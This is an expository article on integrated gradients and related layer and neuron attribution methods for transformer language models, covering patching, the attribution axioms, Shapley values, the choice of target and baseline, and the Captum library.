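# Integrated gradients and related layer and neuron attribution methods for language models

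## What attribution methods ask of a language model

Attribution methods explain a neural network's output by giving each part of the input, or each unit inside the network, a score meant to express how much it contributed to that output. An attribution is one such set of scores. In a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it, the parts of the input are tokens and the internal units are often single neurons. People use attributions to see which words of a prompt drove an answer, or to select a hundred or so neurons for closer study from several hundred thousand.

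Each attribution explains a single number, called the target. A language model outputs a score for every token that could come next, so whoever runs the method has to choose the target. After "The Colosseum is in", it could be the score for "Rome", or the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris".

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, lay out the architecture in the terms that attribution work needs. The model starts by turning each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector opens the residual stream at the token's position, a running sum to which every layer adds two more vectors. If $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ the vector that attention adds and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ the vector that the feed-forward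 block adds, then

$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}.$$

Only attention carries information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes weights over the positions up to the current one, then takes a weighted sum of information from those positions. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It projects the residual vector up to a much wider one, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back down. An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the wide vector just before the projection down. Earlier comparisons often scored the coordinates of the block's output instead, which are different quantities.

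After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, which is one reason researchers often use a logit difference (one token's logit minus another's) as the target.

Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in Arora and colleagues' experiments, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in all. Each neuron has a separate value at every token position, so a 20-token prompt produces about 9.2 million values.

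### Three questions about one sentence

*Algorithm Descriptions*, from the open-source software library Captum, sorts attribution methods by what receives a score and what the score explains. Primary attribution, also called input attribution, scores each input feature for its contribution to the model's output. Layer attribution scores each neuron in a chosen layer for its contribution to the output. Neuron attribution scores each input feature for its contribution to the activation of one hidden neuron. The last two names are easy to confuse, because someone who wants to rank neurons needs layer attribution, not neuron attribution.

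A made-up example shows how the answers can differ. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Suppose instead that two neurons, A and B, do the reading, and that all the arithmetic is linear. Let $x_N$ be 1 when the first word is "Nobel" and 0 when a neutral word stands in its place, and let $x_P$ do the same for "Peace". Then set

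$$A = 3x_N + x_P, \qquad B = 2x_P, \qquad \text{logit of "Prize"} = A + 3B.$$

With both words present, A is 4, B is 2 and the logit is 10.

| What receives a score | What the score explains | Captum's name | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input words | Logit of "Prize" (10) | Primary attribution | "Nobel" 3, "Peace" 7 |
| Hidden neurons | Logit of "Prize" (10) | Layer attribution | A 4, B 6 |
| Input words | Activation of A (4) | Neuron attribution | "Nobel" 3, "Peace" 1 |

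"Peace" matters more than "Nobel" to the output but less to neuron A. Neuron B is more important than neuron A but has a lower activation, so Captum's simplest layer method, which just returns the activations, would rank them in the wrong order.

In a real model, hidden units can represent a concept that no input word names. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used gradient-based scores to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six groups. One group responds to Texas. When they suppressed it, the model still answered with state capitals, but those of other states. The prompt does not contain the word "Texas", so an input attribution cannot assign it a score.

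### The Captum library

Captum is a library for models written in PyTorch, a neural network framework. Facebook AI (now Meta AI) released it as open source at the PyTorch Developer Conference in October 2019 (Lin, 2021, *ELI5*). *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) divides most of the library's algorithms into gradient-based methods, which use derivatives, and perturbation-based methods, which change something and record the effect. Most of the layer and neuron methods are slight modifications of an input method. Integrated gradients, for instance, has input, layer and neuron versions.

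Captum added support for text generation only in version 0.7.0, released in December 2023. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents the new functions. An example in the release notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* reproduces, uses a sentence about a lawyer named Dave in Palm Coast, Florida, that stops just before listing his personal interests. The user marks the name, city, state, job and pronoun as features and supplies a replacement for each (Sarah, Seattle and so on), and the library scores how much each feature affects the continuation. Version 0.8.0 extended the language-model functions to two more gradient-based layer methods.

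The latest version of Captum, 0.9.0, dates from 17 April 2026. The package listing on piwheels, *captum*, shows three releases in 2021, none in 2024 and one each in 2025 and 2026. Captum requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later and has a BSD licence, according to *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, its page on the Python package index (PyPI). The developers have retired Captum Insights, the library's visual interface.

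### Changing a unit and measuring the effect

The most direct way to learn what a unit contributes is to change it and see how the target changes. Ablation replaces the unit's value with a fixed one, either zero or the unit's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

Activation patching replaces a unit's value with the value the same unit takes on another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, explains it with two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). The first pass runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The second runs "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one stored activation pasted in. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough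 to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

Patching allows more control than ablation. Patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre locates the components that process the landmark, and patching in activations from an Italian translation locates those that process the language. However, patching misses any component that responds the same way to the original and substitute prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

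The direction of the patch also matters. In the original Nobel circuit of Heimersheim and Nanda, a single neuron needs both "Nobel" and "Peace". Pasting activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into a run on random words restores "Prize" only at that neuron, because the head supplies only half of what the neuron needs. Pasting in the opposite direction, from random words into "Nobel Peace", breaks the completion at the head, the neuron and the embeddings. When either of two units can produce the completion alone, the pattern reverses, so restoring either one is enough and breaking only one has no effect. Language models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components made up for about 70% of what an ablated one had contributed. *PatchLens* concludes from an unchanged output that the information was elsewhere, but the possibility of backups makes this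 evidence weaker than it assumes.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates the size of this gap for idealised cases. If the target is a cubic polynomial in the activations at two sites, with affine connections (linear plus a constant), patching one site at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of that class of functions. With five sites, the share rises to 71.4%. Counting terms reproduces both figures. A cubic in two variables has ten terms, three of which contain both variables, and a cubic in five variables has 56 terms, 40 of which contain at least two variables. If each variable measures the change from the unpatched run, these terms stay at zero when only one site is patched.

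Even so, patching measures what the model does under a stated change, and researchers therefore use it as the standard for judging scores that take less compute. It needs about one forward pass per unit, or 458,752 passes to cover the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on one prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed the exhaustive procedure on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model that also has 14,336 neurons per layer. One layer took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task. At that speed, Llama's 32 layers would take between half an hour and a little over an hour, and a hundred prompts would take two to five days. Scoring each token position separately takes about one pass for every combination of neuron and position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion such combinations in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022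 DeepMind model, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

### Gradients, and gradient times input

The gradient of the target with respect to a unit is the rate at which the target changes as the unit's value changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the unit by 0.01 raises the target by about 0.03. Nudging every unit in turn would take as much computation as patching. The chain rule avoids this by giving the gradient at one layer from the gradients at the next layer and the slopes of the functions in between. A backward pass applies the rule layer by layer from the target back to the embeddings, so it has to compute the gradients of the hidden units along the way.

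In the two-neuron example, the formula $A + 3B$ gives a gradient of 1 for A and 3 for B. "Peace" enters A with weight 1 and B with weight 2, so its gradient is $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 2 = 7$. Calculating the gradients for the words requires the neurons' gradients first, so the same calculation provides both.

One backward pass yields the gradient for every neuron at every position and takes compute of the same order as a forward pass. To estimate patching effects, researchers multiply each gradient by the difference between the unit's values on the two prompts. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effects for all units with two forward passes and one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient estimate took about 0.3 seconds for a layer that needed a minute or two of patching. An ordinary backward pass handles only one target, however, so neuron attribution for a thousand hidden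 neurons needs a thousand of them.

The two simplest gradient methods in Captum are Saliency, which returns the gradient itself, and Input X Gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the input value. They differ even on a linear model such as $f = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 50$. The gradients are 2 and 0.1, so Saliency ranks $x_1$ far ahead because it has more effect per unit of change. Input X Gradient gives scores of 2 and 5, which add up to the output, 7. Each score is also exactly how much the output drops when that input is ablated by setting it to zero, so for a linear model these scores are the obvious measure of each input's contribution. For text, the method multiplies each coordinate of a token's embedding by its gradient and sums the products. For a hidden layer, it uses the activation in place of the input.

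A transformer is far from linear, and the agreement breaks down in more than one way. Suppose an attention head attends to two positions. Its weight on the first is $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between two internal scores. At $d = 6$ the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is only about 0.0025, so gradient times input gives $d$ a contribution of 0.015. Yet setting $d$ to zero cuts the weight to 0.5, a drop more than thirty times as large. Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B, an open language model, where plain gradient estimates gave low ranks to many attention components whose measured effects were large.

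Multiplication causes the opposite error. In recent transformers, including Llama, an MLP neuron's value is the product of two factors. If the factors are 2 and 3, the value is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, which is twice the neuron's value. Ablation gives the same result, because setting either factor to zero removes the whole 6.

When units multiply or saturate, there is no single natural way to divide the change in the target among them, so the problem is more than a poor approximation. An attribution method therefore needs a rule for dividing the change. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along the whole path from a chosen baseline to the actual input.

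## Integrated gradients and the axioms behind it

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) as a way to divide a network's prediction among its input features. They tried it on image, text and chemistry models, none of them transformers. One text model classified questions by the kind of answer they call for. The attributions showed that it sensibly associated "how many" with numerical answers, but that it also associated "charles" with yes-or-no answers, which doesn't make sense.

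### The formula

Write $F$ for the target, $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and gives feature $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the point passed to the model at that position. The partial derivative is the gradient of the target with respect to feature $i$ at that point. Integrating over $\alpha$ gives the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. The method is therefore gradient times input, except that it averages the gradient over the whole path and measures the input from the baseline instead of from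 zero. As before, a token's score is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding.

Completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in the target, takes two lines to derive. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target's value along the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr).$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the scores, and the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, so

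$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus for line integrals, applied to a straight line.

Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that $F$ is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the theorem needs stronger conditions. Cantor's staircase function rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its gradients would give 0. A more ordinary example is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which has no gradient at any point of the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions with bounded slope that are differentiable at almost every point of the path. That covers networks built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), except on paths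 that, like that diagonal, run along points with no gradient. Llama's activation function is smooth, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Saturation

The function $F(x) = \min(2x, 1)$ rises until $x = 0.5$ and then stays at 1. Its output increases by 1 between the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 1$. The gradient at the input is 0, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so integrated gradients gives $x$ a score of 1.

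The same averaging fixes both of the earlier failures of gradient times input. For the saturated attention weight, with $d$ going from 0 to 6, integrated gradients gives $d$ a score of $0.9975 - 0.5 = 0.4975$, where gradient times input gave 0.015. For the product of 2 and 3, the second factor averages 1.5 as it rises from 0 to 3, so the first factor scores $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The second factor also scores 3, and the two scores add up to 6 instead of 12.

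Stretches of the path where the target does not change can still cause trouble when there are several features, because the features' contributions must cancel there but can each be large. For example, with $F = 10(x_1 - x_2)$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the target stays at 0 along the whole path, but the scores are 10 and −10. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so it does not limit the size of scores that cancel.

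### Steps and the convergence delta

No one can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so software samples the gradient at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use $m$ equal steps and take the gradient at the far end of each:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Bigr).$$

For $\min(2x, 1)$ with five steps, the sample points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradients there are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is $4/5 = 0.8$, an error of 0.2. Sampling at the start of each step would give a score of 1.2.

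Completeness provides a check, because two forward passes give the correct total. Captum calls the discrepancy the convergence delta and defines it as the sum of the scores minus $F(x) - F(x')$, which makes it −0.2 in the five-step example. Captum returns the delta only on request. By default it takes 50 steps, uses an all-zero baseline and applies Gauss-Legendre quadrature. This rule spaces its sample points unevenly and weights them so that $m$ points integrate any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$ exactly. The library also offers four simpler sums with evenly spaced points. Captum's usage guide, *Integrated Gradients*, describes Gauss-Legendre as the fastest to converge. That holds for smooth integrands, but a kink or a narrow spike removes the advantage. On $\min(2x, 1)$ the default settings return exactly 1, but only because the kink is at the midpoint, where the rule's symmetry splits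 the weights evenly.

A delta near zero does not show that the individual scores are right. For example, for $F = \min(2x_1, 1) - \min(2x_2, 1)$, again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), five right-endpoint steps give scores of 0.8 and −0.8 instead of 1 and −1, but the delta is zero because the errors cancel. A large delta, however, always means that at least one score is wrong.

The number of steps a model needs has to be found by testing. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older transformer models, on 100 texts from each of three text-classification datasets. With the large BERT model on news articles, about 60 of the 100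 texts came within 5% at 100 steps or fewer, and 98 did by 1,000. In each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, 95 to 100 texts came within 5% by 1,000 steps. But for a few texts, the error exceeded 700% of the correct total even at 5,000 steps.

Adding steps can increase the error as well as reduce it. Makino and colleagues found that the gradient is close to zero along most of the path and large over a short stretch, whose location differs for each text. In one case, 270 steps missed a spike that 870 steps caught. The error is concentrated on a few words, so it can change which word looks most important. They recommend doubling the number of steps for each text until the error settles. Their reported step counts are probably somewhat too low, because they record the first count at which the error falls below 5%, and some of those drops may be due to chance.

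They also report that plain sums consistently beat Gauss-Legendre, the opposite of what one would expect from Captum's guide. Spiky gradients could explain that. However, the Gauss-Legendre formula in their appendix mistakenly puts the weights inside the gradient's argument, so someone should repeat the comparison before abandoning Captum's default. Singhi and Swain (2024) report in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that choosing better sample points cuts the computation by up to a factor of four. For transformers, checking the delta for every input is better than trusting any fixed number of steps.

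### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. If deleting the top-scoring pixels barely changes a prediction, the attribution method may be at fault, but so may the model, or the deletion may have produced an image unlike anything in the training data. They could not think of a test that separated these explanations. So they listed properties that any attribution method ought to have:

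- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Sensitivity(b), or dummy: if $F$ does not depend on a feature at all, that feature gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give equal outputs for every input, their attributions are identical.
- Linearity: the scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$.
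- Completeness: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

Linearity has a direct use in language models. The attribution of a logit difference is the attribution of the first logit minus that of the second, so one can compute the two separately and subtract. (Completeness and linearity are also premises of an impossibility theorem about what attributions can reveal.)

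Integrated gradients satisfies all six. To show where other methods fail, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote one function as two different networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

When $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output zero. Otherwise, the expressions inside their outer ReLUs are equal. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both output 1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for either network, because the outer ReLU switches on halfway along the path. Captum's guide reproduces these numbers for $f$ with a delta of about 0.00001.

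| Method | Axiom it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Sensitivity(a), completeness | $\min(2x, 1)$ rises by 1 between 0 and 1, but $x$ scores 0 |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | Sensitivity(a) | $f$ falls from 2 to 1 between (3, 0) and (3, 1), but $x_2$ scores 0 |
| DeepLIFT | Implementation invariance | 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$ |
| Ablation | Completeness | For $2 \times 3$, each factor scores 6, for a total of 12 |

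Guided backpropagation and deconvolution are gradient methods that let only positive signals pass back through a ReLU, so a feature that lowers the output can drop out entirely. DeepLIFT and the related layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoid saturation by replacing the gradient at each unit with a ratio of finite changes. Gradients obey the chain rule, so they don't depend on how a network divides its computation into steps. Ratios of finite changes do not always obey it, so DeepLIFT and LRP scores can depend on those steps. Sundararajan and colleagues object that training from different random starting points can produce the same function with different weights, and that the explanation of an output should not depend on which weights training reached.

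An axiom matters only as far as the use requires it, so the table is not a ranking. Ablation, for example, violates completeness but is still a standard for judging other scores.

### From the axioms to the straight line

Integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance, so Sundararajan and colleagues needed a further argument for it. It has four steps:

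1. An attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness.
2. Only path methods satisfy all four.
3. An attribution method should also preserve symmetry.
4. The only path method that preserves symmetry is the one that uses the straight line.

A path method adds up gradients along some curve $\gamma(t)$ that starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and reaches the input when $t = 1$:

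$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

The derivation of completeness works for any such curve, but different curves divide the total differently. For $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas observe that the score of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature 1/2. The curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives 1/3 and 2/3, although the two features play identical roles in $F$. The proof of the fourth step generalises this example. Wherever one coordinate is ahead of another along a path, one can construct a symmetric function that changes only on that stretch and gives the two features unequal scores.

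### Cost sharing and Shapley values

The second step comes from economics. Suppose $F(x)$ is the cost of a project that has to meet the demands $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ of several participants, who must split the bill. The Aumann-Shapley rule, which goes back to a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, raises all demands from zero in fixed proportion and charges each participant the marginal cost of their own demand at each point along the way. This gives the formula for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on a 2004 cost-sharing theorem by Eric Friedman for the claim that only path methods satisfy the axioms.

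The ordinary Shapley value treats each feature as either absent (at its baseline value) or present (at its input value). To compute it, one adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all $n!$ orders. Each order traces a path along the edges of the box between baseline and input, so the Shapley value is an average of $n!$ path methods. If each feature is split into many small slices and the slices are added in random order, all features grow at nearly the same relative rate, and the path stays close to the straight line used by integrated gradients. The two methods agree in the limit of ever smaller slices, which *OperatorSHAP* (2026) sets out formally.

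The rules can disagree sharply on whole features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole straight line between them, so integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between them is somewhat subjective. But the score of 0 is a serious flaw for anyone who wants scores that predict interventions, because setting $x_2$ to 0 reduces the output to 0.

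*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives another example, which favours integrated gradients. For the function $x_1^{100} x_2$, with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zero, the Shapley value splits the output evenly between the inputs. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ makes up 100 of the 101 factors in the product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find this split more equitable.

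The two methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so estimating the Shapley value from even one sampled order of features takes 10,000 calls to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the Shapley value runs the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may not resemble anything in its training data. This concern also applies to integrated gradients, because a point halfway between a baseline and a word's embedding is usually not the embedding of any word.

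### Gaps in the proof

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that the second step is false as stated. Friedman's theorem, which is about costs, assumes that $F$ is zero at the baseline, has continuous derivatives and never decreases when a demand grows, and it considers only rules that never charge a negative amount. A language model's logit can decrease when a feature grows, and attributions sometimes have to be negative. Without Friedman's restrictions, the four axioms admit methods that his theorem excludes.

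A path that doubles back can give a feature a negative score even when the function never decreases as that feature grows. Suppose the path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the unit square (right, up, left, down), then goes right and up to (1, 1). For $F = x_1 x_2$, this path gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The sum is correct, and linearity, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance also hold. But $F$ never decreases on the square when either feature grows, so a path that only moves forwards, or an average of such paths, could not produce a negative score. When paths can double back, completeness also no longer implies sensitivity(a), because a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input can change along the path and receive a nonzero score. Methods that bend the path, like the one in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025),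 therefore keep all the axioms other than symmetry only if no coordinate reverses direction, and they may lose symmetry even then.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if $F$ never decreases along any forward-moving path from the baseline to the input. Together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity(b), this axiom singles out averages of forward-moving path methods. The proof adds to $F$ a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and uses linearity to remove the added function's contribution. They extended the result to networks with ReLU and max units. They left open whether the original axioms single out averages of path methods in general, including paths that double back.

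The extra axiom is plausible for inputs but less obviously right inside a network, where a hidden neuron's activation may rise and then fall as the input moves along a straight line. Conductance, the part of an integrated-gradients attribution that flows through a hidden unit, follows such a path, and Lundstrom and colleagues themselves cite it as a reason to keep paths that double back.

The fourth step also has a gap. Symmetry preservation applies only to two features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas give a path that is straight in exactly those cases and bends in others, by an amount that grows with the difference between the values. Attribution along this path satisfies the axiom but is not integrated gradients. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line. But in a language model the features are real-valued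 embedding coordinates, and two coordinates almost never have equal values, so symmetry preservation by itself puts almost no constraint on the path.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when one changes a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match. One can then rescale any problem so that the baseline is all zeros and the input all ones. All features then have the same baseline value and the same input value, so symmetry requires the path to follow the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line between the original baseline and input.

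Even the repaired argument assumes a single path. The Shapley value, which averages over many paths, also satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b), symmetry, non-decreasing positivity and affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify using a single path because it takes less computation, which is a good practical reason but does not show that the scores are more accurate. Two of their other theorems do not assume a single path. One uses proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when $F$ depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (1, 2), integrated gradients gives 9 and 18, as the axiom requires, while the Shapley value gives 10 and 17. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for features of a model. The other theorem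 uses symmetric monotonicity, which requires that if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between baseline and input, its score per unit of change is at least as large too.

The theorems based on proportionality and symmetric monotonicity derive the straight-line path of integrated gradients from their axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the case for the path when it concludes that every characterisation of integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. However, someone who prefers the Shapley value has no reason to accept the axioms used in these theorems. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

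Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of path from the choice of how to assign scores along it in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*. They prove that once the path is fixed, adding up gradients along it is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. The proof relies heavily on one axiom: a feature's score may depend on the model only through the rate at which that feature changes the target at each point of the path. The theorem does not determine the path, which they choose with a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic images. Someone who runs integrated gradients with default settings also chooses a path, by accepting a straight line from an all-zero baseline.

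## Choosing the output, the baseline and the path for text

The score of a word in a prompt depends on the target output, the baseline and the path from the baseline to the input, so it has no definite meaning until all three are specified.

### Which output to explain

Imagine a model with only three possible next tokens, "Rome", "Paris" and "the", whose logits are all 0 at the baseline. The input word "city" adds 2 to the logits of "Rome" and "Paris", and "Colosseum" adds 3 to the logit of "Rome". Integrated gradients gives the two words these scores:

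| Target | "city" | "Colosseum" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome" | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Logit of "Rome" minus logit of "Paris" | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Log probability of "Rome" | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

With the plain logit as target, "city" gets credit for making any city more likely. Subtracting the logit of "Paris" removes that credit, because "city" doesn't change the difference between the two logits. If the rival were "the", the scores would be 2 and 3 again, so the scores from a contrastive target depend heavily on the choice of rival.

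The log probability also makes a comparison, but with the whole vocabulary. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $p_v$ its probability, then

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_v e^{z_v}, \qquad \nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v.$$

The second term is the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. When token $y$ has nearly all the probability, that average is close to the gradient of $z_y$, so the two terms nearly cancel. In the example, the probability of "Rome" rises from 1/3 to 0.95 along the path, so the last part of the path adds little to either score.

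A contrast can also be between two whole responses. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) steers a model by changing its activations as it generates text, and uses attributions to find the tokens on which to base those changes. The attribution target is the log probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 47.4% accuracy with this target, against 45.3% when the target was the log probability of one response. For Qwen2.5 7B the figures were 59.9% and 57.0%. TruthfulQA suits a contrastive target because it rewards choosing true answers over false ones.

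A target can also be the model's confidence or its entire prediction, rather than a particular token or response. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores input tokens for their influence on each. Its Temperature Scope method uses the length of the final hidden vector as the target, because a longer vector pointing the same way gives a more sharply peaked distribution. Its Fisher Scope method covers the whole distribution. A plain gradient fails here because Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far a distribution has moved, is at its minimum at the unchanged input, so its gradient there is zero. Fisher Scope instead uses the curvature to find the direction in which a small shift of the final hidden vector changes the distribution most, then measures how strongly each token can shift the vector in that direction.

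Each of these scopes needs one backward pass. In most settings tested, they matched or beat methods that target the correct token's logit. The tests removed the top-scoring tokens and measured how much the correct token's log probability fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

### From embedding coordinates to tokens

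A gradient method scores every coordinate of a token's embedding, so each token in Llama 3.1 8B gets 4,096 scores. The two common ways to combine these into one score per token are to add them up with their signs and to take their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

Signed sums and norms can rank tokens in opposite orders. If one token has coordinate scores of 3 and −3 and another has 1 and 1, the signed sums are 0 and 2 but the norms are 4.2 and 1.4. The signed sum preserves completeness and shows whether a token raised or lowered the target, while the norm does neither. Liu and colleagues prove that the norm of a plain gradient is proportional to the largest first-order change in the target that a nudge of fixed size to the embedding could cause. The norm does not have this meaning for integrated gradients, because the coordinate scores are products of gradients and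 input differences.

Captum takes the signed sum, and a comment in its source code cites code by one of the inventors of integrated gradients that does the same. Nguyen and colleagues also take the signed sum. Liu and colleagues use the norm for every gradient method they compare, including integrated gradients.

### Answers of more than one token

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Integrated gradients is linear in the output, so each input's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for the answer's tokens.

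For each token of the answer, Captum's gradient class for language models appends the preceding answer tokens to the prompt, runs the chosen attribution method on the new token's log probability, and discards the scores of the appended tokens. The output is a table with a row for each answer token and a column for each prompt token. Summing each column gives that prompt token's score for the whole answer. A 15-token answer takes 15 runs, or 750 gradient evaluations at the default 50 steps.

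Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* lists more options for the perturbation class. The class can explain probabilities as well as log probabilities, but an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the token scores no longer add up to the answer's score. By default, the class runs the model one answer token at a time. A single pass over the whole answer is faster but may give slightly different logits. LIME and KernelSHAP, which fit a simple model to the effects of many random perturbations, return scores only for the whole answer.

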